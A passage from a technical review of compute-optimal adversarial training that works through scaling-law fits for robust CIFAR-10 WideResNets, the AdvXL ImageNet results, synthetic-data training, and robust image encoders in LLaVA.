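Since η is positive and ζ is negative, a higher FID raises the irreducible loss and shrinks the part that more images can remove. At FID 1.65, E′ is 0.561 and B′ is 7.53.

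### Deriving the best split

For WideResNets with ten-step TRADES, training takes FLOPs = 7822 × N × D. A fixed budget therefore fixes the product N × D. Call that product F, so that F = FLOPs/7822 and D = F/N. Substituting for D leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = A × N^(−α) + B′ × F^(−β) × N^β + E′

As N grows, the first term falls, but the second rises because there is less compute left for images. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying the derivative by N and rearranging gives

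α × A/N^α = β × B′/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger network lowers the loss by as much as 1% more images. If the left side is bigger, compute should move from images to the network, and if the right side is bigger, it should go the other way. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

N* = G × F^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G) × F^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB′)^(1/(α+β))

The fitted α and β are almost equal, so both exponents are close to a half. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 for the network and 0.52 for the images. With ten times the compute, each should therefore grow a little more than threefold. This is close to the Chinchilla result for language models.

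Both reducible terms also shrink along the optimal path in proportion to F^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about F^(−0.117), so doubling the budget removes about 8% of the reducible loss.

### The earlier record's budget

Wang and colleagues set their record of 70.7% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million examples. This gives F = 2.67 × 10¹⁶, and the run used about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

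With images of FID 1.65, the steps are:

- αA = 0.24 × 6.69 = 1.606 and βB′ = 0.23 × 7.53 = 1.731
- G = (1.606/1.731)^(1/0.47) = 0.852
- N* = 0.852 × (2.67 × 10¹⁶)^0.489 ≈ 93 million parameters
- D* = 2.67 × 10¹⁶ / 93 million ≈ 287 million images

The optimum is a network about a third of the size, trained on nearly three times as many examples. The next table applies the formula to other splits of the same budget. The last column uses the regression line to convert the loss to accuracy under 40-step PGD.

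| Parameters | Examples | Network term A/N^α | Image term B′/D^β | Total loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 742 million | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 70.8% |
| 53 million | 504 million | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.730 | 71.1% |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 122 million | 219 million | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.729 | 71.1% |
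| 178 million | 150 million | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 71.0% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 316 million | 84 million | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.735 | 70.6% |

The optimum is very flat. Predicted accuracy stays within 0.4 points of the best for networks of 36 to 267 million parameters. One reason is that the irreducible loss of 0.561, which no split changes, makes up 77% of the total. The other is that changing the split lowers one of the two remaining loss terms but raises the other, which mostly cancels the gain.

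Even so, the earlier record used too large a network and too few images for its compute. By the formula, doubling its images would have added 1.2 points, while doubling its network size would have added 0.7. An optimal split could have reached the same loss with 23% less compute.

A flat optimum is also hard to locate. The published exponents are rounded to two decimals, and changing α within its rounding error moves N* from about 80 to 108 million. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted coefficients to all the runs, which give 88 million, while their own calculation gave a network size of 79 million. According to the table, these choices differ by less than 0.1 points, so the exact size hardly matters.

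A bigger question is whether the formula holds at the optimum, which needs 287 million images. The largest set used in the fit had 100 million, and the main fit excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images. The formula therefore needed testing at the optimum with new runs.

### How image quality changes the split

Better images change both the best accuracy and the best split. The next table gives the results of the same formula for four of the generator settings, again with a budget of 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

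| FID | Irreducible loss E′ | Best network | Best number of images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 0.667 | 177 million | 151 million | 65.0% |
| 2.48 | 0.586 | 109 million | 244 million | 69.8% |
| 1.82 | 0.567 | 97 million | 276 million | 70.9% |
| 1.65 | 0.561 | 93 million | 287 million | 71.2% |

Improving the images from FID 6.79 to 1.65 adds six points of accuracy, far more than any change in the split. Even the step from 1.82 to 1.65 adds about 0.3 points, as much as raising the training budget by roughly a quarter. The regression line was fitted to the best images, so the accuracies for the poorer ones are approximate.

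The parametric formula has one weakness with poor images. It assumes that the image term keeps shrinking at the same rate however many images there are, but extra samples from a poor generator eventually stop helping. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted another formula with a quality bottleneck:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + ( B/D + (Q × FID)^(κ/β) )^β + E′

Inside the large brackets, B/D shrinks with more images, while the other part depends only on their quality. Once B/D is the smaller of the two, adding more images has little effect. With A = 6.0, B = 7,000, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22 and κ = 0.6, this one formula fitted the runs on all seven sets, including the worst.

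The two pieces are equal when D = B / (Q × FID)^(κ/β). Adding images beyond that number would lower the image term by at most another 14%.

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images at which quality matters as much as quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 0.3 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 4 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 28 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 440 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 1.0 billion |
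| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 1.1 billion |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 1.3 billion |

These figures could be off by a factor of two or three because κ is rounded to one decimal, but their range is wide enough that the pattern still holds. For five-step EDM, the limit is below the smallest set in the grid, so every run on those images exceeded it. For the best generators, the limit is several times the largest set anyone has trained on. This explains why, in the envelope fit, so much of the extra compute went to the network when the images were poor.

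With a quality bottleneck, there is no simple formula for N* and D*, so Bartoldson and colleagues solved for them numerically. For the earlier record's budget and FID 1.65, the solution is about 88 million parameters and 300 million images, nearly the same as before. The two formulas' solutions diverge at larger budgets. For 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the parametric formula gives 239 million parameters and the bottleneck formula about 295 million, because image quality starts to limit the benefit of more data and a larger network becomes the better use of compute.

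### Smaller networks for a little more compute

Because the optimum is flat, it is possible to train a smaller network for longer and reach the same loss at little extra cost. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how much. If the network is ω times the optimal size, the number of images has to grow by the factor

ω_D = [ 1 − (ω^(−α) − 1) × (A/N*^α) / (B′/D*^β) ]^(−1/β)

Training compute changes by a factor of ω × ω_D. This factor does not depend on the budget or the image quality because the ratio of the network term to the image term is β/α at the optimum. The published coefficients give the following.

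| Network size relative to optimum | Images relative to optimum | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7.9× | +97% |
| 1/2 | 2.3× | +14% |
| 3/4 | 1.4× | +2% |
| 1 | 1× | – |
| 2 | 0.55× | +10% |
| 4 | 0.35× | +41% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network from its optimal size takes about 10% more training compute, while the rounded coefficients give 14%. Either way, the smaller network needs half the compute for each prediction, so the savings soon exceed the extra training compute. At the earlier record's budget, they offset the extra 14% after about 2.2 billion predictions.

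Shrinking the network further isn't worthwhile, because a network a quarter of the optimal size takes about twice the training compute. It may take even more, since the formula seems to overestimate how well small networks do on very large datasets. For the WideResNet-28-10, it predicts a gain of about 0.75 points from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs, but Wang and colleagues measured 0.2.

### Testing the split with new networks

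Bartoldson and colleagues then trained new networks at sizes between the optima of at least two of their fits. Most of these runs used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, and the generated images came from the three best generators.

A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained at the earlier record's budget, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack and 93.11% on unaltered images, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for the earlier record. It needs 30% as much compute per prediction as the earlier record's model. In other runs at about that budget, AutoAttack accuracy fell as the network grew, as the formula predicts.

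The gain of 0.9 points is larger than the 0.4 points the formula predicts for the change in split alone. Better images probably explain much of the rest, since Wang and colleagues used images with an FID of about 1.8. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.7 points from the new split and the better images combined. The run also looks less impressive compared with the modified WideResNet-70-16 of Peng and colleagues, which had already reached 71.07% with as many parameters as the earlier record.

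With about seven times the compute, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters and 500 million examples reached 73.71%, the highest on the leaderboard at the time. The examples came from 300 million different generated images, some used twice. The parametric formula would have split this budget into 239 million parameters and 767 million examples, but the predicted difference is only 0.05 points.

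The next table compares the formula with the measured results. It uses an FID of 1.82 for the earlier record and 1.65 for the other two runs. The number of examples for the WideResNet-82-8 is calculated from its compute budget.

| Run | Parameters | Examples | Training FLOPs | Formula, 40-step PGD | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.5% | 70.7% |
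| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.6% | 73.7% |

The near-perfect match is partly luck. Accuracy under AutoAttack is about a point lower than under 40-step PGD, and allowing for that, all three networks did better than the formula by a little over a point. Some of this gap may arise because these three networks were trained with real images and the runs used for the fit were not. The differences between runs are a better test, because a constant offset cancels out. The formula predicts a gain of 3.1 points from the earlier record to the largest run, and the measured gain was 3.0, which is a good result for a formula extended to five times as many images as the fit used.

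A further run matched the earlier record with 20% fewer training FLOPs, close to the 23% that the formula gives. Another run used 300 million generated images once each, with no real images, and reached 71.7%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy rises slowly with compute. Doubling the compute and splitting it optimally adds about 1.0 percentage points at the earlier record's budget and 0.8 at the budget of the largest run. With perfect images and unlimited compute, robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

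### Whether anyone has passed 73.71%

Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs and reached about 75% robust accuracy (74.97% in their text, 74.94% in their main results table), using 1.5 times the compute of the WideResNet-94-16. At the speed they report, the run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, part of one of Google's AI supercomputers.

That much extra compute should add about 0.45 points by the WideResNet formula. The transformer gained more than 1.2 points, so most of its lead comes from the architecture or the training recipe. It trained on each of its 50 million generated images about eight times, so a fresh image for every example is evidently not essential, even at 500 million examples.

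The transformers also gain from longer training about as much as the formula predicts for a WideResNet. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs added 2.8 points to the ViT-L/2, and the formula predicts 2.5 for five times as many images at a fixed network size. Tripling the epochs added 1.2 points to the smaller ViT-B/2, against a predicted 1.8. The optimal WideResNet sizes do not carry over to transformers, because transformers have different FLOPs per parameter and would certainly have different coefficients in the formula.

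RobustBench does not list the ViT-L/2. Its top entry by best known robust accuracy is still the WideResNet-94-16, and the July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* contains no CIFAR-10 model from after 2024. The training recipe has also changed little. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues still described ten-step TRADES with diffusion-generated images as the state of the art.

### The break-even price of attack steps

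All of these results used ten attack steps (K = 10). Bartoldson and colleagues did not vary K or estimate what fewer steps would be worth, but their formula can be used to estimate how much robust accuracy would be gained by spending the compute freed by a weaker attack on model size and data. Using fewer steps is worthwhile only if the weaker attack lowers robust accuracy by less than that gain.

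With TRADES, cutting the attack from ten steps to two lets the same budget cover 27/11 ≈ 2.45 times as much N × D. Along the optimal path, this multiplies the reducible loss by 2.45^(−0.117) = 0.90. At the earlier record's budget, the reducible loss at the optimum is 0.167, so it falls by 0.0167. Multiplying that decrease by the slope of 0.7496 gives about 1.25 points.

The next table repeats this for other numbers of steps and other budgets. The smallest budget is that of the WideResNet-28-10 run described earlier.

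| Attack steps | Extra N × D | Value at 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Value at 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | Value at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6× | 1.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 2.1× | 1.7 points | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 2.5× | 2.1 points | 1.25 points | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 3.0× | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |

Freed compute helps less at larger budgets because less reducible loss remains. The gain also depends on the pass count, so under the "K times" rule the estimated gain from cutting to two steps would be 2.2 points instead of 1.25.

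How the freed compute is divided between network and examples hardly matters. At the earlier record's budget, the best split would be a network of 144 million parameters trained on 454 million examples. Putting all the freed compute into the network, which allows 228 million parameters on the original 287 million examples, gains 1.2 points, and so does putting it all into examples. The formula leaves out the compute for generating images, and generating another 167 million would take roughly half of the entire training budget. Since the split matters so little, a larger network or repeated images would be the sensible choice.

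On CIFAR-10, training with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's well-tuned two-step attack scored 1.6 points lower than training with ten steps for the same number of epochs. The freed compute is worth 2.1 points at the smallest budget in the table, but less than 1.6 points at the two larger ones. On those numbers, two steps would be better for a modest run and slightly worse for a record attempt. With the poorly tuned two-step attack in Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments, which lost 3.1 to 4.5 points, ten steps would be better at every budget.

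The newer one-step methods look better. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET scored half a point lower than multi-step training but trained 2.7 times faster. If training time tracks compute, the saved compute would add about 1.4 points at the earlier record's budget, nearly three times the gap. But the gap was measured on a small network trained without generated images, and it may not stay at half a point for a network ten times the size.

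The calculation also assumes that a weaker attack lowers accuracy by a fixed amount and doesn't change the rest of the formula. All the coefficients come from ten-step runs, and fewer steps could change any of them. If a weak attack mainly raises the irreducible loss E′, its disadvantage would stay constant as the budget grew while the benefit of the compute it saves would shrink, so weak attacks would make most sense for small budgets. If it mainly slows learning, through A and B′, more compute would gradually shrink the disadvantage.

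## Weaker attacks with larger models and more data on ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 formula of Bartoldson and colleagues can estimate the benefit of the compute freed by a weaker attack, but all their runs used ten attack steps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues weakened the attack on ImageNet and put the compute into much larger networks and datasets. They applied their training method, AdvXL, to networks of up to a billion parameters and datasets of more than a billion images. Their best network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with the previous best of 59.6%.

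### Two stages

AdvXL pre-trains a network for a long time on small images with a weak attack, then fine-tunes it briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. Nearly all the networks are vision transformers, and halving an image's height and width cuts their compute to a quarter.

By default, pre-training covers 256 million examples at 112×112 pixels, with one PGD step of 4/255. This equals 200 passes over ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images. Fine-tuning uses the same images at 224×224 pixels with three steps, for 20 to 30 passes. The largest networks pre-train at 84×84 pixels with two steps, and their final versions get a short third stage at 336×336.

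Images collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so for those datasets AdvXL borrows the loss from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network to produce matching outputs for an image and its caption:

L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ]

Here vᵢ is the image network's output for image i, tᵢ is the text network's output for its caption, n is the number of pairs in the batch and τ is a learned constant. The first term is small when caption i matches image i better than it matches the other images in the batch, and the second is small when image i matches caption i better than it matches the other captions. The attack changes the image to raise this loss. The text network comes from the team's earlier CLIP-style training and stays frozen, so only the image network learns.

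### Attack steps in each stage

Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of steps in one stage at a time, using a ViT-B/16 (a transformer with 87 million parameters and 16×16-pixel patches) on ImageNet-1K. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Attack steps | Varied in pre-training, with 3 in fine-tuning | Varied in fine-tuning, with 1 in pre-training |
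|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% (73.0%) | 50.6% (75.0%) |
| 2 | 52.6% (72.1%) | 52.3% (73.2%) |
| 3 | 52.5% (71.8%) | 52.5% (73.0%) |

Extra attack steps in pre-training did not improve robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about a point. By the 2K + 3 count, three-step pre-training takes 1.8 times as much compute as one-step pre-training, which makes the whole run take about 1.5 times as much.

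This is unusually good evidence for using a weak attack. Most comparisons at equal epochs favour the stronger attack, but here the one-step run did at least as well with less compute. It would therefore also win at equal compute, unless longer training somehow made it worse. The run showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting, which fits the earlier evidence that one step is fairly safe on ImageNet at 4/255.

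In fine-tuning, the second step added 1.7 points and the third added 0.2, similar to what Singh and colleagues found when they trained with a single attack strength throughout. Each step increased the compute of the whole run by about 10%. In a later experiment with a larger transformer, doubling the compute through longer pre-training added 2.2 points, so a 10% increase would add roughly 0.3. The second fine-tuning step is therefore clearly a better use of compute than longer pre-training, and the third is about equal to it.

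Fine-tuning matters far more than the number of steps it uses. The ViT-B/16 had 39.3% robust accuracy before fine-tuning. One-step fine-tuning at full size raised this by 11.3 points, and using three steps instead of one added another 1.9. Wang, Li and colleagues found that spending the same compute on longer pre-training gave much worse results.

The opposite choice, a stronger attack with a short schedule, seems to work poorly on ImageNet. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a ViT-B trained with a five-step attack for only 10 epochs to save time. With the paper's improvements to the recipe, the model reached 38.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 14.5 points below AdvXL's ViT-B/16, which took about four times the compute. The recipes also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the schedule.

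Adversarial training can also be replaced by a method with no attack. Rodriguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the size of the loss gradient with respect to the unaltered image, and got over 90% of the performance of three-step training with 60% of the compute. This is about the same compute as one-step training, which takes 5/9, or 56%, of the passes of three-step training. In the AdvXL ablation, one-step fine-tuning kept 96% of the three-step robust accuracy.

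### Most of the saving comes from small images

AdvXL saves much more compute by shrinking images than by weakening the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues compared three ways to cut the number of patches in pre-training: resizing the image, hiding random patches, and keeping only one large block of patches. The results below include the full-size fine-tuning stage.

| Pre-training input | Pre-training compute | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Accuracy on unaltered images |
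|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224, all patches | 1.0× | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Resized to 160×160 | 0.5× | 53.9% | 74.7% |
| One block, half the patches | 0.5× | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| Random half of the patches | 0.5× | 51.9% | 72.0% |
| Resized to 112×112 | 0.25× | 52.5% | 73.0% |
| One block, a quarter of the patches | 0.25× | 49.3% | 70.6% |
| Random quarter of the patches | 0.25× | 46.5% | 67.3% |
| Resized to 96×96 | 0.18× | 49.9% | 70.0% |

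Resizing is the best of the three, presumably because a small picture still shows the whole scene. Pre-training at 112 pixels lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points. It cuts pre-training compute by a factor of four but total compute by a factor of only about 2.7, since fine-tuning takes the same compute either way. Whether this is a good trade depends on the data. If doubling the compute adds 2.2 points, then 2.7 times the compute should add about 3 points, more than the 2.0 lost. But the 2.2-point gain comes from a run with ten times as many distinct images. On ImageNet-1K alone, longer training gave diminishing returns, so full-size images may be the better use of a budget there.

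In the record run, ViT-g/14, a network with about a billion parameters, was pre-trained on 5.12 billion examples at 84×84 pixels. With 14×14-pixel patches, each image has 36 patches instead of 256 at full size, which cuts compute by a factor of 7. Using two attack steps instead of three cuts it by only a further factor of 1.3.

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times the compute. Their counting rule gives that figure if every image is 336 pixels wide, but about 8.5 times if every image is 224 pixels wide.

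The second pre-training step also looks questionable. It takes about a quarter of the record run's compute and added 0.1 points in the ViT-B/16 ablation. The team did not repeat that ablation on its larger networks, where a second step might matter more or guard against a collapse. Whether to keep the third fine-tuning step hardly matters, because it takes only about 2% of the run's compute.

### Converting the compute figures

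The AdvXL totals use a different count from the one in earlier sections. A ViT-B/16 with 87 million parameters does about 4.3 billion multiply-adds on a 112-pixel image (49 patches) and 17 billion on a 224-pixel image (196 patches). Charging K + 1 passes per example then gives

256 million × 2 × 4.3 billion + 38.4 million × 4 × 17 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸

The published figure is 0.5 × 10¹⁹, so it must follow this rule and count each multiply-add as one FLOP. Under the 2K + 3 count with two FLOPs per multiply-add, all the totals are 4.5 to 5 times as large, but the ratios between runs barely change.

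On that basis, the record run took about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly twice the compute used to train the WideResNet-94-16 that holds the CIFAR-10 leaderboard record. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, but each example in the CIFAR-10 run took 27 passes, compared with 7 in the record run.

### Network size, data and schedule

The larger AdvXL runs were meant to show the effect of scale, but they also work as an experiment in splitting a budget. The next table gives compute in units of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, as published, and accuracy under 20-step PGD. Every run ended with the same fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion, filtered from a pool ten times as large.

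| Network | Pre-training data | Pre-training examples | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
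| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K alone, making the network larger soon yields little improvement for the added compute. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points for 3.4 times the compute, while going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points for another 3.4-fold increase. Part of the second increase came from using two pre-training steps for ViT-H and one for ViT-L, but even with one step, ViT-H would have taken about 2.7 times the compute of ViT-L.

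The cleanest comparison in the table changes the data. Pre-training the ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K, with the same number of examples and compute, added 1.4 points. The model trained on each image about 20 times instead of 200. Generated images showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

The extra data also made longer training and a larger network worthwhile again. Tripling the number of pre-training examples from ImageNet-21K added 2.2 points and doubled the compute. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H then added 2.2 points for 2.4 times the compute, compared with 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K. The gain came even though the ViT-H pre-trained on 84-pixel images, which have as many patches as the 96-pixel images that lowered the result by 2.6 points in the ViT-B/16 ablation.

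A ViT-L with more varied data and a longer schedule beat a ViT-H on ImageNet-1K by 3.4 points and used 40% less compute. At about 8 units of compute, the ViT-L with LAION-400M beat the ViT-H with ImageNet-21K by 1.7 points, using 9% more compute. Both comparisons favour more data over a larger network, up to a point. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that network size and data should grow together, as the CIFAR-10 formula also implies.

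The last two rows each changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these runs how much each change contributed. The move from ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M replaced labels with captions and also changed the source of the images and the length of the run. The final row changed the network, dataset, schedule, image size and number of steps, and gained 6.0 points for 4.4 times the compute. That is about 2.8 points per doubling, far more than the 0.8 to 1.0 that the CIFAR-10 formula gives at large budgets, and the team saw no sign of saturation.

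The advantage of transformers also depended on scale. With the same two-stage recipe on ImageNet-1K, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% and the transformer ViT-B/16 reached 52.5%. With LAION-400M and larger models, ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5% and ViT-L/16 reached 62.2%. The team could not train Swin, a transformer that compares patches within 7×7 windows, on 112-pixel images because they leave a grid of only 3×3 in its last stage.

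### How far the record supports weak attacks

The two largest networks were pre-trained on DataComp-1B, and the final stage at 336 pixels raised their scores further. The table compares them with earlier networks under AutoAttack. The last two columns show results for attacks that none of these networks trained on. One limits the Euclidean size of the change to 2, and the other limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes to 75.

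| Network | Test image size | Compute | ε = 4/255 | Euclidean limit | Sum limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | 224 | 1.8 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same network | 320 | 1.8 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L, previous best | 224 | 5.3 | 59.6% | – | – |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 336 | 39.6 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 336 | 63.4 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

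The ViT-g/14 took 12 times the compute of the Swin-L and gained 11.4 points. It took 1.6 times the compute of the ViT-H/14 and gained 1.2. (The AdvXL paper lists the ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, but its compute totals imply about 640 million.)

Larger test images explain a little of AdvXL's lead. Singh and colleagues gained 1.7 points on their ConvNeXt-L by testing it at 320 pixels, with no further training. If the Swin-L gained as much, AdvXL's lead would shrink to just under 10 points. Larger images also take more compute per prediction. A transformer processes 2.25 times as many patches at 336 pixels as at 224.

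The compute totals for both the ConvNeXt-L and AdvXL are incomplete. The 1.8 units for the ConvNeXt-L leave out the ordinary training that produced its starting weights. If that training ran for 300 epochs at three passes per image, it took about as much compute as the 100 epochs of three-step adversarial training. The AdvXL total leaves out the compute used to train the text network. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the size of this network hardly matters, with 62.2% for a base or large text network and 62.3% for a huge one. They did not try training without a pre-trained text network.

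The most important missing experiment is a matched run with a strong attack. The AdvXL networks trained on a thousand times as many distinct images as the Swin-L and had up to five times as many parameters, so the 11.4-point difference alone is weak evidence about attack strength. A fair test would spend the same compute on three-step pre-training with fewer examples. By the pass count, that would be 4.0 billion examples instead of 5.12 billion for a ViT-H or ViT-g. Going by the ViT-L runs on ImageNet-21K, the reduction would lower robust accuracy by about half a point. Three-step pre-training would have to gain more than that to be worthwhile, and on the ViT-B/16 it gained nothing. The case for weak pre-training attacks is good, but the evidence comes much more from that one small ablation than from the record result.

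### Generated images on ImageNet

The extra data can also be generated images instead of web images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both the network and the number of generated images and reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Earlier attempts with generated images had brought only limited improvements. The result is about half a point above the ViT-g/14, a difference of 27 images on a standard test set of 5,000, so the two are practically level.

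When Wu, Huang and colleagues scaled up, the training loss began to oscillate and the network then overfitted to the attacked training images, so they had to develop strategies to limit this. On CIFAR-10, adding enough generated images had been enough to stop robust overfitting, but their results suggest that on ImageNet the training strategy needs attention too. They credit the gains to synthetic data and larger networks together. The results therefore support using more data and larger networks, but don't settle whether a weaker attack helps.

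Generated images also help at a much smaller scale. In 2026, Huang and colleagues generated 4 million ImageNet images with a diffusion model and used them to fine-tune two DINOv3 networks, which were pre-trained without labels. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The last column shows results with their added loss term, which is based on diffusion features.

| Network | Generated images | Ordinary adversarial training | With diffusion features |
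|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.9% | 55.5% |

The gains of 4.9 and 3.3 points from generated images were measured from low starting points. Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% with a ConvNeXt-B of about the same size after 250 epochs on real images alone. A longer or better-tuned run without generated images may therefore achieve much of the same gain. The adversarial training budget also leaves out the large amount of compute used to pretrain the DINOv3 weights.

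### What the leaderboard leaves out

The RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard doesn't reflect any of this scaling. *VanillaBench* found 30 networks on it in July 2026, none newer than 2024 and 29 trained without extra data. The top entry, a Swin-L, had 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.12% robust accuracy, almost 9 points below the ViT-g/14's robust accuracy. The Swin-L uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network's features after training. On CIFAR-10, the leading MeanSparse entry lost about two points under an attack stronger than AutoAttack, so 62.12% may also be a little high.

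Researchers who choose networks from the leaderboard miss the most robust ones. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew its extra test networks from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries as of February 2025. The leaderboard is still useful for splitting a training budget because it shows what ImageNet-1K alone can support, which appears to be around 60%.

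### Robust encoders inside multimodal models

A large pre-training run is easier to justify if other projects can reuse the network. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested such reuse by putting different image networks into LLaVA, which feeds an image network's output into a language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They trained LLaVA in the usual way with each network, then attacked the images.

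The table gives average CIDEr scores on two datasets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The attack is a strong combination of PGD variants with a limit of 8/255, twice the limit used to train the robust networks. FARE is an earlier method that adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's image network while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network.

| Image network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
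|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ordinary training | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXL ViT-L, pre-training only | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXL ViT-H, pre-training only | 100.0 | 44.2 |

The AdvXL networks kept far more of their performance under attack than the alternatives, and the best of them matched ordinary CLIP on unaltered images. The fairest comparison is between AdvXL's ViT-L and FARE, because the two networks are the same size. Under attack, the ViT-L scored 41.6 on captioning and 25.9% on questions about images, while FARE scored 13.0 and 14.2%.

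The versions without the ImageNet fine-tuning stage did best. Fine-tuning had added 13 points for classification on a ViT-B/16, but in a system that has to describe any picture, it lowered the ViT-H's score under attack from 44.2 to 32.9. Malik and colleagues attribute the strength of the pre-trained networks to the captions they learned from, which tie image features to language. Fine-tuning on 1,000 class labels probably weakens that tie. Fine-tuning also used a stronger attack, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the labels, so it is not evidence that more attack steps hurt. Someone building a general-purpose image network could still skip the fine-tuning stage.

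Whether further adversarial training works also depends on starting from a robust network. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP network, its caption score on unaltered images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8 and its scores under attack fell to zero. With the AdvXL ViT-L, the same kind of training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question answering from 25.9% to 30.2%. Updating the image network as well lowered the caption score to 35.1.

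They used three attack steps for this and compared them with one and five. On COCO, one of the caption datasets, the scores under attack were 42.1 for one step, 43.5 for three and 42.7 for five. On a set of questions about images, the scores were 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. The tests used 500 images per dataset, which is too few to rank three steps above five. But five steps take about 1.4 times as many passes as three and brought no visible benefit.

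## How far the fitted curves can be extended

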